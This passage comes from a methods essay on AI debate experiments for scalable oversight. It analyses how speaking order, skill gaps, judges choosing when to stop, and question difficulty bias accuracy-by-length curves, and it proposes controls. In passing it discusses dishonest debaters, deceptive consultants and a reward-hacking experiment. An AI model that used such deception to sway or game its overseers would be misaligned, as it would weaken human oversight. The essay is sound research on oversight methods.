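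Even if the first-speaker effect is real, it may be specific to this format. The first speaker introduced the case to a judge who knew nothing about it, and so had an unusually good opportunity to frame the dispute. The last speaker couldn't introduce new evidence in the rebuttal, so they had less to gain from going unanswered.

### How order distorts the accuracy curve

Suppose an experimenter lengthens a debate one turn at a time. Without any order effect, the judge would be 75% accurate at every length, but a debater's chance of winning is 10 percentage points higher when it speaks last than when its opponent does.

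| Turns | Honest debater speaks first | Honest debater speaks second | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 6 | 70% | 80% | 75% |

If the honest debater always speaks first, accuracy alternates between 70% and 80% as turns are added. An experimenter who tested only three and six turns would see a 10-point decline. If they assumed that errors compound without recovery, they would infer an error rate of about 4.4% per turn. A straight line fitted to the results for three to six turns would fall by two points per turn, while one fitted to two to five turns would rise by two. In the reward-hacking experiment described earlier, the side that speaks last also alternates between the one-, two- and three-turn debates.

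A first-speaker advantage that fades over rounds would produce a smoother decline in accuracy. If the honest debater always opens, and framing the debate adds five percentage points to accuracy in a one-round debate but nothing by the sixth round, accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

Cutting a long debate short can also leave arguments unanswered. Suppose the dishonest debater introduces a misleading quote in round three and the honest debater explains it in round four. A judge who stops after three rounds sees the quote but not the explanation. If many debates follow this pattern, accuracy dips at three rounds and recovers at four, even though the debaters argued the same way throughout.

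When an experimenter cuts six-round debates at various points, only the full versions contain claims that debaters saved for the last round. If these claims help the dishonest debater more, accuracy may hold steady for five rounds and drop at the sixth. A sudden drop at the longest length is therefore a reason to check what debaters introduced in their final speeches.

### Remedies and the effects that remain

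Adding whole rounds instead of single turns keeps the same side speaking last, which removes the zigzag. In the example, if the honest debater always spoke first, accuracy would be 70% at two, four and six turns. That curve is flat, but the advantage of speaking last still makes it five points too low. Having the honest debater speak first in half of the debates corrects this error, as long as both sides gain equally from speaking last. If speaking last adds three points to the honest debater's chances but ten to the dishonest debater's, accuracy is 78% when the honest debater speaks last and 65% when the dishonest debater does. The average is 71.5%, still below 75%.

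Simultaneous speeches give both sides the same information in every round, including the last. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. The speeches still appear in some order on the page, and that order had a large effect on the small judge models. Writing simultaneously also reduces the number of speeches that can respond to the opponent, from 2n − 1 to 2n − 2 in a debate of n rounds.

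Kenton and colleagues compared turn-based debates with simultaneous ones. In the turn-based debates, only Bob could rebut his opponent's final argument. Judge accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, and they concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. However, they varied which answer came first, so Bob was presumably the honest debater about half of the time. An advantage from speaking last would then raise accuracy when Bob was honest and lower it when Alice was, as in the last column of the table above. Comparing how often Bob won under each format would be a better test.

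Judging the same question in both orders can reveal an effect that doesn't show in the average. With simultaneous speeches, the experimenter can present the same text in the other order. With alternating speeches, this would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the debaters have to argue again with the other side starting.

The experimenter should swap the debaters' labels separately from their speaking order. Suppose the judge is 84% accurate when the honest debater comes first and is labelled A, 80% when it comes first as B, 74% when it comes second as A and 70% when it comes second as B. Accuracy is 10 points higher when the honest debater speaks first and four points higher when it is labelled A. Changing both at once would show only the combined gap of 14 points.

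Running both orders doubles the number of judgements, and it isn't always necessary. Kenton and colleagues found that it gave the same average accuracy as randomising the order, with slightly less variation. A fixed order is riskier. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues always listed the correct answer first when they used a single order, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was.

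Hiding the end point discourages debaters from saving claims for the last round. If each round has a one-in-three chance of being the last, a debater who holds a claim back for one round has a one-in-three chance of never using it. Random endings still leave some exchanges unfinished. One solution is to give each side a short closing reply that can't introduce new evidence, similar to the rebuttals in the detective debates. In debates about a hidden story, the software that verifies quotes could enforce this by rejecting any quote that hadn't already appeared in the debate. The last speaker could still reinterpret an old quote, and the opponent couldn't answer.

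## Unequal debaters and the evidence each round adds

A better debater can gain a little in every round, whether or not it speaks last, by choosing better quotes or finding more flaws in its opponent's case. These gains add up as the debate gets longer. If the dishonest debater is the better one, judge accuracy falls with each added round. This decline looks like compounding errors, although no mistake carries over from one round to the next.

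### A judge who adds up evidence

A simple model shows how this works. The judge starts undecided, and round i shifts its belief towards the truth by m_i on average. Each round also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which stands for chance events such as a misread sentence. The judge adds up the shifts and picks the answer that the total favours. If the noise in each round is independent, the total after n rounds has a standard deviation of √n, and the chance of a correct verdict is

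P(correct) = Φ(Σm_i/√n)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

With a steady shift of 0.3 per round, accuracy rises from 62% after one round to 73% after four and 82% after nine. Longer debates help because evidence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, while noise grows only in proportion to √n.

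If the dishonest debater is better by 0.5 per round, the steady shift becomes −0.2, and accuracy at the same lengths is 42%, 34% and 27%. Accuracy falls as the debate gets longer because the honest debater tends to lose each new round.

Accuracy can also fall when the honest debater starts well ahead. It may use its best quotes in the first round, have nothing new for the second, and then lose ground to an opponent that saved some material.

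| Round | Shift in this round | Total shift | Accuracy if the debate ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 58% |

An experimenter who assumed that each added round turns a constant share of the remaining correct verdicts into wrong ones would estimate that share at about 10% from the first and last results. That rate predicts that 71% of verdicts will be correct after two rounds and 64% after three, both of which match the table.

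The second round favours neither side, but it adds noise, so accuracy drops. To keep accuracy at 79%, the round would have to shift belief by 0.33 towards the truth. In general, accuracy falls unless a new round adds at least 41% to 50% as much evidence as the average earlier round.

All this assumes the judge doesn't discount empty rounds. A judge that ignored everything after the first round would stay at 79%, and capable judges may do something like this. In the model, the empty second round would change about one verdict in five, but when *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed the rebuttals, only 1–6% of verdicts changed in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions. The falling curve is therefore more plausible for weak judges.

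### How much debaters contribute

Michael and colleagues measured the information each round gave the judge. They divided the judge's final probability for the correct answer by the initial one, took the base-2 logarithm and averaged it over the rounds. Moving from 50% to certainty in the correct answer is worth one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from debates between people and about zero from debates between copies of GPT-4.

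Judges still chose correctly in 78% of the GPT-4 debates, so zero bits doesn't mean they learned nothing. The measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. A judge who always moves from 50% to 95% confidence gains 0.93 bits when right and loses 3.32 when wrong. At 78% accuracy, these gains and losses cancel out. Judges were 84% accurate with human debaters, which would give this judge an average gain of 0.25 bits, or 0.09 per round over the average of 2.7 rounds. A six-point difference in accuracy could therefore account for the entire difference in bits.

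The quotes are better evidence of a difference in skill. The two human debaters together quoted an average of 362 characters of new text per round, compared with 127 for GPT-4. Of the text GPT-4 quoted, 35% was repeated, compared with 3% for people. A debater has little to repeat in its first speech, so GPT-4's share must have been higher in later rounds. If it quoted the same amount in every round and repeated nothing in the first, nearly half of the text it quoted later was repeated. It can't have run out of new text to quote, because the quotation limit let the debaters reveal only about 1.8% of the story per round.

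Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues also found that the wrong debate verdicts they reviewed were most often caused by the honest side using evidence poorly. Khan and colleagues' debaters repeated quotes despite instructions that there was "no advantage to repeating quotes".

Neither study shows how the evidence changed from round to round. The closest measurement comes from the model that Khan and colleagues used to select speeches. It gave the honest debater's speeches better odds as the debate went on. But the model's input included the earlier rounds, so its scores mix the strength of the new speech with any lead from those rounds. It also compared each new speech with a stock sentence instead of the opponent's real reply.

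These results from 2023 and 2024 are now out of date as a guide to what AI debaters can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader discussed a UK policy by text with a member of the public. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters.

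When the researchers then coached the debaters and held a model to roughly human message length and writing speed, the model's lead over them disappeared. These conversations had no opposing speaker and no correct answer, so they don't show how accurate a debate judge would be. They do suggest that a skill gap depends on how much each side can write. Dividing a fixed number of words among more rounds may also shrink the gap, because each speech is shorter.

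Counting claims wouldn't reliably measure the evidence in a round. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive.

The same speeches can also help one judge and not another. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides of every debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% before the debates to 90% after them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this fall may be due to chance (p = 0.068). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, extra turns helped weaker judges more. The researchers had expected this, because a judge that can't solve the problems has to rely more on the debaters. Each m_i therefore depends on the judge as well as the round.

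### Elo ratings

An Elo rating expresses a player's skill as a single number, fitted to the results of many games. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the expected share of debates that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament to rate 20 debaters, which they built from four language models and different methods for improving speeches. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because stronger debaters gained more from arguing for the correct answer. In the evidence model, m rose when both sides improved by the same amount.

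The ratings didn't carry over well from model judges to human judges. A version of Claude 2.1 rated 139 points above a version of GPT-3.5 with model judges, but the two produced very similar results with human judges.

Ratings also depend on the length of the debate. Suppose two debaters differ by a steady 0.3 per round and neither answer is easier to defend. The better debater wins 62% of one-round debates, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 84 points. Its lead is 169 points in four-round debates and 259 in nine-round debates. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the better debater improves as a debate goes on.

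Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to study a different skill gap, the one between judge and debater. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on three-round debates. Judge ratings rose with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Debater ratings stayed roughly flat.

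The flat line is hard to reconcile with Khan and colleagues' result. The debater role wins when the judge is wrong, so if stronger debaters made judges more accurate, debater ratings should fall as ability rises. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, which may be too few to reveal a modest slope.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well debate would work if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Across a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they put the chance of success at 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge guessing in a single debate. The strongest and weakest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so this estimate extrapolates the fitted lines well beyond the data. They also assumed that the steps were independent, though they acknowledge that dependencies "could compound or attenuate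 errors".

Their ratings don't show what happens when one debater is better than the other, and a single rating for each model can't show whether its skill changes during a debate. An honest debater that gains a steady 0.1 per round totals 0.4 after four rounds, the same as the debater in the table that used its best quotes first. Both win 58% of four-round debates against the same opponent, so they would get the same rating. But over the four rounds, accuracy rises from 54% to 58% with the steady debater and falls from 79% to 58% with the other.

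An overall rating can hide a decline with depth in the same way. Suppose the honest debater's error rate rises in steps of two points, from 2% at the first level of an argument tree to 12% at the sixth, for an average of 7%. Without recovery from errors, a constant rate of 7% predicts 65% accuracy at six levels, close to the true 64%. If the rise continues, accuracy at twelve levels is 18%, but the constant rate predicts 42%.

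### Separating skill from compounding

Using the same model on both sides removes differences between models, but the model may still be better at one role than the other. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, probably because their training had encouraged honesty. If a dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is always right without the debate having tested anything. Michael and colleagues saw a similar weakness in consultancy, where judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one general position so that the two sides wouldn't drift into agreement.

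When the debaters are different models, the experimenter should have them argue each question twice, swapping answers the second time. This differs from swapping the speaking order. Khan and colleagues averaged the results of both assignments to stop easy answers from inflating a debater's rating. The average is less useful for an accuracy curve. In the table, having the correct answer is worth 0.3 per round, and one debater is better than the other by 0.5.

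| Rounds | Better debater is honest | Better debater is dishonest | Average | Equal debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 42% | 60% | 62% |
| 4 | 95% | 34% | 64% | 73% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 82% |

With equal debaters, accuracy rises by 20 points between one round and nine. With unequal debaters, the average accuracy over both side assignments is almost flat, because in long debates the better debater nearly always wins when it is honest and usually wins when it isn't. Swapping sides reveals the skill gap, but averaging the results doesn't show what accuracy would have been with equal debaters. The accuracy curves for the two assignments should appear separately.

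Rating skill separately for each round would show whether the honest debater gets weaker. To measure how much the fourth round contributes, the experimenter can show one judge the transcript through round three and another the transcript through round four, then compare the probabilities they assign to the correct answer over many debates.

The honest debater's fourth speech could still be weak either because it has run out of good evidence or because a mistake in the first round left it defending a bad position. To find out which, the experimenter can correct its mistakes in the first three rounds and have it write the fourth speech again. If the new speech is much stronger, compounding caused at least part of the original decline, but if it is just as weak, the earlier mistakes didn't cause the weakness.

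A fixed stock of evidence prevents debaters from using their best quotes first. Before the debate, the experimenter could choose 12 quotes for each side, have other people rate how strong each quote is, and give each debater two per round in random order. Khan and colleagues' software already checked quotes against the story, so it could check them against this list instead. A one-round debate in which both sides receive all 12 of their quotes at once would contain the same evidence as a six-round debate, so the amount of evidence couldn't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

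This control also removes debaters' choice of quotes, which is a large part of their skill and a common source of error in both studies. Running the same questions with a free choice of quotes would show how much that choice matters. If accuracy fell in longer debates only when debaters chose their own quotes, the likely cause would be which evidence they chose or when they presented it.

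## When harder questions get longer debates

The confounds described so far can arise even when the experimenter decides how long each debate lasts. Another arises when the judge or the debaters decide, because the length is then endogenous, meaning that it depends on what happens in the debate. A judge may settle an easy question after one round and need five for a hard one, so comparing one-round debates with five-round debates also compares easier questions with harder ones.

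### How judges decided when to stop

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could stop after any round. Their score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty, certainty in the correct answer scores 0, a probability of 50% scores −1 and a probability of 10% scores −3.3. Judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

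Michael and colleagues included the penalty because debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually reveal the whole story. They chose 0.05 so that a judge at 90% confidence would still gain from a round that raised their confidence by two percentage points. For an undecided judge, a round has to raise confidence in one of the answers to about 63% to outweigh the penalty. Above 99.4% confidence, no further round can improve the judge's score enough to offset it.

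A judge who follows this score therefore stops when nearly certain or when another round seems unlikely to help. In feedback sessions, the group advised judges of AI debates to consider ending uninformative debates even if their confidence was still low. A debate may therefore be short because it was easy to judge or because the judge gave up on it.

| Condition | Mean rounds | Judge accuracy | Mean score |
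|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| AI debate | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI consultancy | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

Human debates were the shortest and the most accurate, but this doesn't mean extra rounds lowered accuracy in the other conditions. Judges said it was hard to get new quotes out of GPT-4. Human consultants quoted plenty, but Michael and colleagues think the consultants' skill at deception kept judges unsure. In both cases, whatever made the judge unsure probably made the session longer too.

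The scores also show that judges didn't follow their incentives closely. In every condition except human debate, the average score was below −1, the score a judge could have earned by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Debate length therefore depended on the judge's patience as well as on the question.

### Easy questions finish first

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Judges are right about 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, however long the debate lasts. After each round, they have a 70% chance of ending the debate if the question is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. The table shows the results for 2,000 debates, leaving out those that last longer than four rounds.

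| Rounds | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 86% |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 80% |
| 3 | 63 | 147 | 74% |
| 4 | 19 | 103 | 70% |

Accuracy falls by 16 points even though debate length has no effect on it. If the experimenter had fixed the number of rounds, accuracy would have been 80% at every length.

As in the earlier examples with tired judges and fading evidence, the decline looks like compounding because a constant error rate of 6.8% per round would fit it almost perfectly.

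The curve can fall even when extra rounds help. Suppose each round after the first raises accuracy on hard questions by three points, to 74% in four-round debates. Overall accuracy still falls from 86% after one round to 77% after four, because longer debates include a larger share of hard questions.

The questions in the real experiment probably differed less than this, since they all came from the HARD subset of QuALITY. Even so, debaters who had read the story rated the question completely ambiguous 10% of the time and favoured the supposedly wrong answer another 3%. An ambiguous question could easily keep a judge undecided for several rounds and then force them to guess.

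Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly affected the outcome. If it did, verdicts on the same question should vary less than verdicts overall. For human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall. But this check could miss a large difference in difficulty. In the invented example, the variance would be 0.14 within questions and 0.16 overall, a gap of only 0.02. The standard error of the within-question figure is at least 0.03, because the reported averages imply that at most about 50 questions had more than one human debate.

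### Verdicts that come too early

Judges can also stop too soon, which lowers accuracy in short debates. In the review of wrong verdicts described earlier, six of the 24 wrong debate verdicts (25%) came after a single round, and another two (8%) came immediately after the judge had changed their mind.

Across all 154 human debates, 16% of verdicts were wrong, so six errors would make one-round debates less accurate than average if there were fewer than about 38 of them. The number of rounds had a standard deviation of about 1.1. A bell curve with that spread would put roughly 20 debates at one round, and their accuracy would be about 70%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the shortest debates may have been among the least accurate.

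In the debate about the spy and the Cubans, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 30% after the first round, 60% after the second and 99% after the third. If the judge had stopped the debate after one round instead of three, the verdict would have been wrong.

Early stopping and difficulty can combine to make accuracy peak at an intermediate number of rounds. Suppose judges in the earlier example end 20% of debates after one round out of impatience, and are right in 60% of those. The other 80% follow the original pattern. Accuracy is now 77% in debates that end after one round, 80% after two, 74% after three and 70% after four. An experimenter might conclude that two rounds is the ideal length.

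That conclusion could be partly true, because a second round might well have corrected some of the hurried verdicts. But the decline after two rounds would still come entirely from the harder questions. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first and after any change of mind. This should prevent many early mistakes, but hard questions would still get the longest debates.

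### Stopping at a confidence bound

A judge who always stops at 90% confidence is running something like a sequential test, in which an investigator collects evidence until it passes a preset bound. If the judge's confidence matches their real accuracy, they will be right 90% of the time at every debate length, whatever each round contributes, so the stopping rule makes the accuracy curve flat. Actual judges were somewhat overconfident, and were right in 88% of the human debates they ended with at least 95% confidence.

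The curve falls if the judge uses the same bound for every question without knowing which ones are hard. Suppose each round favours the correct answer 80% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and the judge stops when one answer is two rounds ahead. The correct answer then wins 94% of the time on easy questions and 69% on hard ones. These figures are the same whatever the debate's length, because the contest starts again from zero whenever the two answers draw level. But the answers draw level more often on hard questions, so those debates last longer.

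| Rounds | Accuracy when the judge decides when to stop | Accuracy when the experimenter fixes the length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 70% |
| 4 | 81% | 77% |
| 6 | 78% | 81% |
| 8 | 76% | 84% |

In the last column, the judge hears every round and picks the answer that is ahead, or tosses a coin if they are tied. The questions and the evidence in each round are the same in both columns. Extra rounds make this judge more accurate, but they appear harmful when the debates are sorted by the length the judge chose.

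### Comparing debates of the same length

The experimenter wants to measure how a debate's length affects the verdict. The question's difficulty affects both, so length and accuracy are related even if neither affects the other. The progress of the debate also affects both. If the honest debater hasn't found the decisive quote, the judge is likely to ask for another round and is also more likely to choose the wrong answer. Adjusting for difficulty would therefore remove only part of the bias.

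Comparing only debates of equal length can create a new bias. Length is a collider, meaning that it has several causes. Among debates of the same length, those causes become correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose consultancy is as accurate as debate on both easy and hard questions, but judges in consultancy are half as likely to stop after each round. Both formats are 80% accurate overall, but among three-round sessions, accuracy is 82% for consultancy and 74% for debate. A three-round debate is fairly long, so it probably concerns a hard question, whereas a three-round consultancy is fairly short and more often concerns an easy one. In the real sessions, human consultancy also ran longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7 for human debate. Comparing sessions of the same length would probably have made consultancy look better than it was.

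### The same problem in models' reasoning traces

Researchers face a similar problem with reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer and usually control its length. Longer traces tend to be less accurate. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one.

Much of the link between length and error comes from question difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that token count mainly tracks difficulty. Models used about 4,000–11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. *OckBench* (2025) found that, across nine settings, OpenAI's reasoning models also generally used more tokens on problems that models solved less often.

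Adjusting for difficulty reduces this confound but may not remove it. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. After they controlled for subject and difficulty level, accuracy still fell by 3.16 percentage points per 1,000 tokens for o1-mini and by 1.96 for o3-mini at its medium setting. They suggest that models may reason longer about problems they can't solve, or that longer reasoning may have more chances to go wrong. Controlling for difficulty level isn't enough to separate these explanations, because problems within the same broad level can still differ greatly in difficulty.

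Comparing repeated attempts at the same question removes differences between questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question from each of ten models and compared each trace with the average for its question. Longer traces were still less accurate for most models, especially on harder mathematics questions. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models' wrong answers were on average over 5,500 tokens longer than their correct answers to the same problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed more thinking, but that shorter attempts at the same question did better.

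Repeated debates would be most informative on questions of medium difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length was related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model sometimes solved. On the easiest and hardest questions, accuracy barely changed with length.

Even a comparison within one question doesn't show that length causes errors, since a model may keep writing because it is already struggling. What a long trace indicates also depends on the model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark peaked at 93.3% for moderately short traces and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. Accuracy was almost unrelated to length for QwQ and Qwen3, which normally write long traces. Similarly, five rounds may be a sign of trouble for one judge and routine for another.

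Directly changing how much a model reasons can give a different result from sorting its traces by length. o3-mini used more than twice as many tokens at its high setting as at its medium setting, and Ballon and colleagues found that it was about 4% more accurate, even though longer traces were still less accurate within each setting. But in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), raising the reasoning effort on questions about what people believe and intend reduced accuracy on a complex benchmark and didn't significantly change it on two simpler ones.

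Some of the damage in long traces seems to come from earlier mistakes. Feng and colleagues took 240 traces that ended in wrong answers, cut out a failed line of reasoning and had the model continue from there. Removing the first failed attempt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 21% to 29% and GPT-oss-120B's from 28% to 36%. The gain may be smaller for a typical failed attempt, because the test included no traces that ended in correct answers.

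Cutting an attempt also shortens the trace, so the researchers tried replacing the attempt with a short summary. For GPT-oss's first failed attempt, this raised accuracy only to 29.5%, which suggests that the idea in the attempt did most of the harm. In the other three comparisons, the summary preserved most of the gain from cutting, so length may have contributed there. Carried-over mistakes and harder questions can therefore both lower accuracy in long traces, and perhaps in long debates.

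### Agreement, dropped runs and deeper questions

Letting the debaters decide when to stop creates a different selection effect. In pilot debates, Michael and colleagues let each debate run until both sides agreed to end it. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated its case, and someone who has read the story may forget how little the judge knows. The short debates would then include many in which the honest side was overconfident, and the long ones many in which at least one side thought it was losing. Lin and colleagues stopped each debate once the sides agreed on the level of risk, which also tends to leave the disputed cases for the later rounds.

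Technical limits can remove hard questions from the longest debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* excluded questions on which the models repeatedly exceeded the provider's output limit. These made up less than 5% of each dataset, and the researchers compared formats only on questions with valid results in every format. Removing 5% of debates could raise an accuracy of 80% to at most 84%, so the exclusions probably had a modest effect.

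The loss could be larger in an experiment on debate length, because each round is another chance to exceed the limit. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, with accuracies of 95% and 65% again, and debates on hard questions have a 5% chance of failing in each round. After six rounds, 26% of the hard debates are missing. Accuracy among the remaining debates is 82%, compared with 80% after one round. Dropped runs would thus make long debates look better, whereas they look worse when judges spend longer on hard questions. Using only questions whose debates finish at every length makes the comparison fair, but the results then apply to an easier set of questions.

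Comparisons of depth have a related problem, because questions that need deeper arguments may also have harder sub-claims at every level. Suppose the honest debater's error rate is 2% per level on questions of depth two, 4% at depth four and 6% at depth six. Without recovery, accuracy is 96%, 85% and 69%. If an experimenter assumed that the four extra levels caused the whole decline between depths two and six, they would estimate an error rate of about 8% per level, higher than the true rate at any depth. Assigning the number of rounds at random wouldn't correct this estimate, because depth and sub-claim difficulty are both properties of the question.

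## Experiments that set the length by chance

An experimenter can stop hard questions from getting longer debates by choosing each debate's maximum number of rounds at random (a randomised cap). A hard question is then as likely to get one round as six. This works on natural questions such as those in QuALITY, but it measures the effect of rounds, not depth. Measuring the effect of depth requires argument trees with known truth.

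### Setting up the debates

Suppose an experimenter runs three debates on each of 300 QuALITY questions, capped at one, three and six rounds. For each question, a coin toss decides whether the honest debater speaks first. If the debaters are different models, a second toss decides which of them argues for the correct answer. Both assignments stay the same at all three caps, so any difference between the three verdicts on a question comes from length or chance. Across the 300 questions, each speaking order and each assignment of sides appears about half the time at every length.

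A fresh judge then reads each transcript. A model judge can start each transcript with an empty context. With human judges, three different people have to judge the three debates, because someone who has read the one-round debate already knows some of the evidence. Michael and colleagues were stricter and let each participant judge only one question per story.

The simplest version makes every debate run to its randomly assigned cap. If judges can stop earlier, the experimenter should still compare debates by their assigned cap, because the number of rounds used again depends on difficulty. This comparison dilutes the effect of the extra rounds by including debates that never used them. If 40% of debates would go past the third round, and raising the cap from three to six lowers overall accuracy by two percentage points, accuracy falls by five points among the debates that used the extra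 rounds. When judges can stop early, neither they nor the debaters should know the cap, since it could change their behaviour even in debates that end before reaching it.

The same questions also have to remain in the sample at every length. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, the majority verdict of a panel of judges was right in 82.2% of 600 cases before the judges saw one another's views. After three rounds of discussion, it was right in 92.4% of the 291 cases that still had readable verdicts. The majority had already been right in 91.8% of those 291 cases before the discussion, so most of the ten-point difference came from losing the other cases, on which the judges had been much more divided.

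### Truncating, rerunning and asking after every round

There are three ways to get verdicts at several lengths.

| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the debate at each length | The effect of holding a longer debate, including how debaters plan for it | New speeches each time add noise |
| Cut one long debate at several points | The effect of reading more of the same debate | Debaters wrote the early speeches for a long debate |
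| Ask one judge after every round | How a judge's belief changes during a debate | Asking may change later answers |

If the debaters don't know how long the debate will last, their early speeches can't depend on its length, so the first two methods give the same accuracy on average. Cutting long debates is then the better choice, because it uses fewer resources and gives less noisy results.

If the debaters do know the length, comparing the two methods shows how much their planning matters. Suppose judges are right in 80% of debates planned for two rounds, 76% of six-round debates cut after two, and 74% of full six-round debates. The longer format lowers accuracy by six points. Four of those points come from weaker speeches in the first two rounds, perhaps because debaters were saving evidence, and only two come from judges reading the other four rounds.

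*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed rebuttals, which is close to truncation. The proposer's solution was the same in the short and full versions, so differences in the solution couldn't explain a change in the verdict.

Asking the same judge for a probability after every round gives the most data per judge. Michael and colleagues' judges gave their probabilities this way, but the records are hard to use for a study of length because the debaters could see the probabilities and respond to the judge's doubts, and because the later probabilities come only from debates the judge chose to continue. An experiment on length would need to hide the probabilities from the debaters and run every debate to the end.

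Giving an early judgement can also change a later one. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with six simplified criminal cases from Poland. Each case had a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, in either order. The model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 at the end of every trial, and in some trials also halfway through. The researchers ran 720 trials for each model and compared the results with an earlier experiment on lawyers, judges and members of the public.

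In people, an intermediate rating made the most recent evidence count for more (p = 0.004). GPT-4o gave higher final guilt ratings after an intermediate rating, whichever part of the evidence came last. GPT-5.2 was less sensitive, and its final ratings rose only when the incriminating part came last. The effect was larger when Bessis and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating.

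If debate judges behave like the people in this experiment, asking them for a verdict after every round will shift the accuracy curve towards whoever spoke last. Asking a second time can change verdicts even without new evidence, and in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* it changed more than 10% of them.

Asking a random half of the judges for a verdict only at the end would show whether the earlier questions affect the final verdict. Another control is to ask some judges to reconsider without giving them a new speech. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) made a similar comparison between groups of models that debated and groups that only reflected on their answers. After three rounds, debate produced limited gains in accuracy over reflection and more unanimous mistakes.

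With model judges, the experimenter can avoid this problem by giving each partial transcript to a new copy of the judge, which has no memory of earlier answers. This is the same as truncation with fresh judges, and it makes repeated questioning unnecessary unless the experimenter wants to know how one judge's belief develops.

### Beliefs before the debate

A judge may already know the answer before a debate, so accuracy afterwards doesn't show what the debate contributed. Carro and colleagues therefore asked judges for an answer before and after the debate, in five experiments with a total of 507 people and over 40 experiments with language models. GPT-5.2 became more accurate (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate (p = 0.068). An experimenter who saw only their final accuracies, 90% and 79%, might conclude that debate had helped both judges, since both did much better than chance.

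The gain is barely significant at the usual 5% threshold, and the fall isn't significant. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares the number of verdicts that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. The test appears to treat every verdict as independent, although each question came up twice, once in each order, so the evidence for both changes may be somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

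Judges' earlier beliefs also show differences between groups. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% in the consultancy group. Debate's lead is about nine points if we compare only final answers, and about 19 if we compare the changes. The larger figure probably overstates debate's advantage, because many people must have been guessing, and a group that guesses badly the first time will tend to do better the second time even if it learns nothing. With a regression that includes each judge's first answer, we don't have to choose between the two comparisons.

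In an experiment that varies debate length, the judge's belief before the debate gives the accuracy at zero rounds. Without that baseline, if accuracy is 85% after one, three and six rounds, the judge may have learned a lot from the first round or nothing from any of them.

The earlier belief varies less when the judge can't see the story. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. The earlier belief is still worth recording for model judges, because the stories are in the public domain and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data probably included them. A judge that has memorized a story would be unusually accurate before the debate starts.

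### A regression for length

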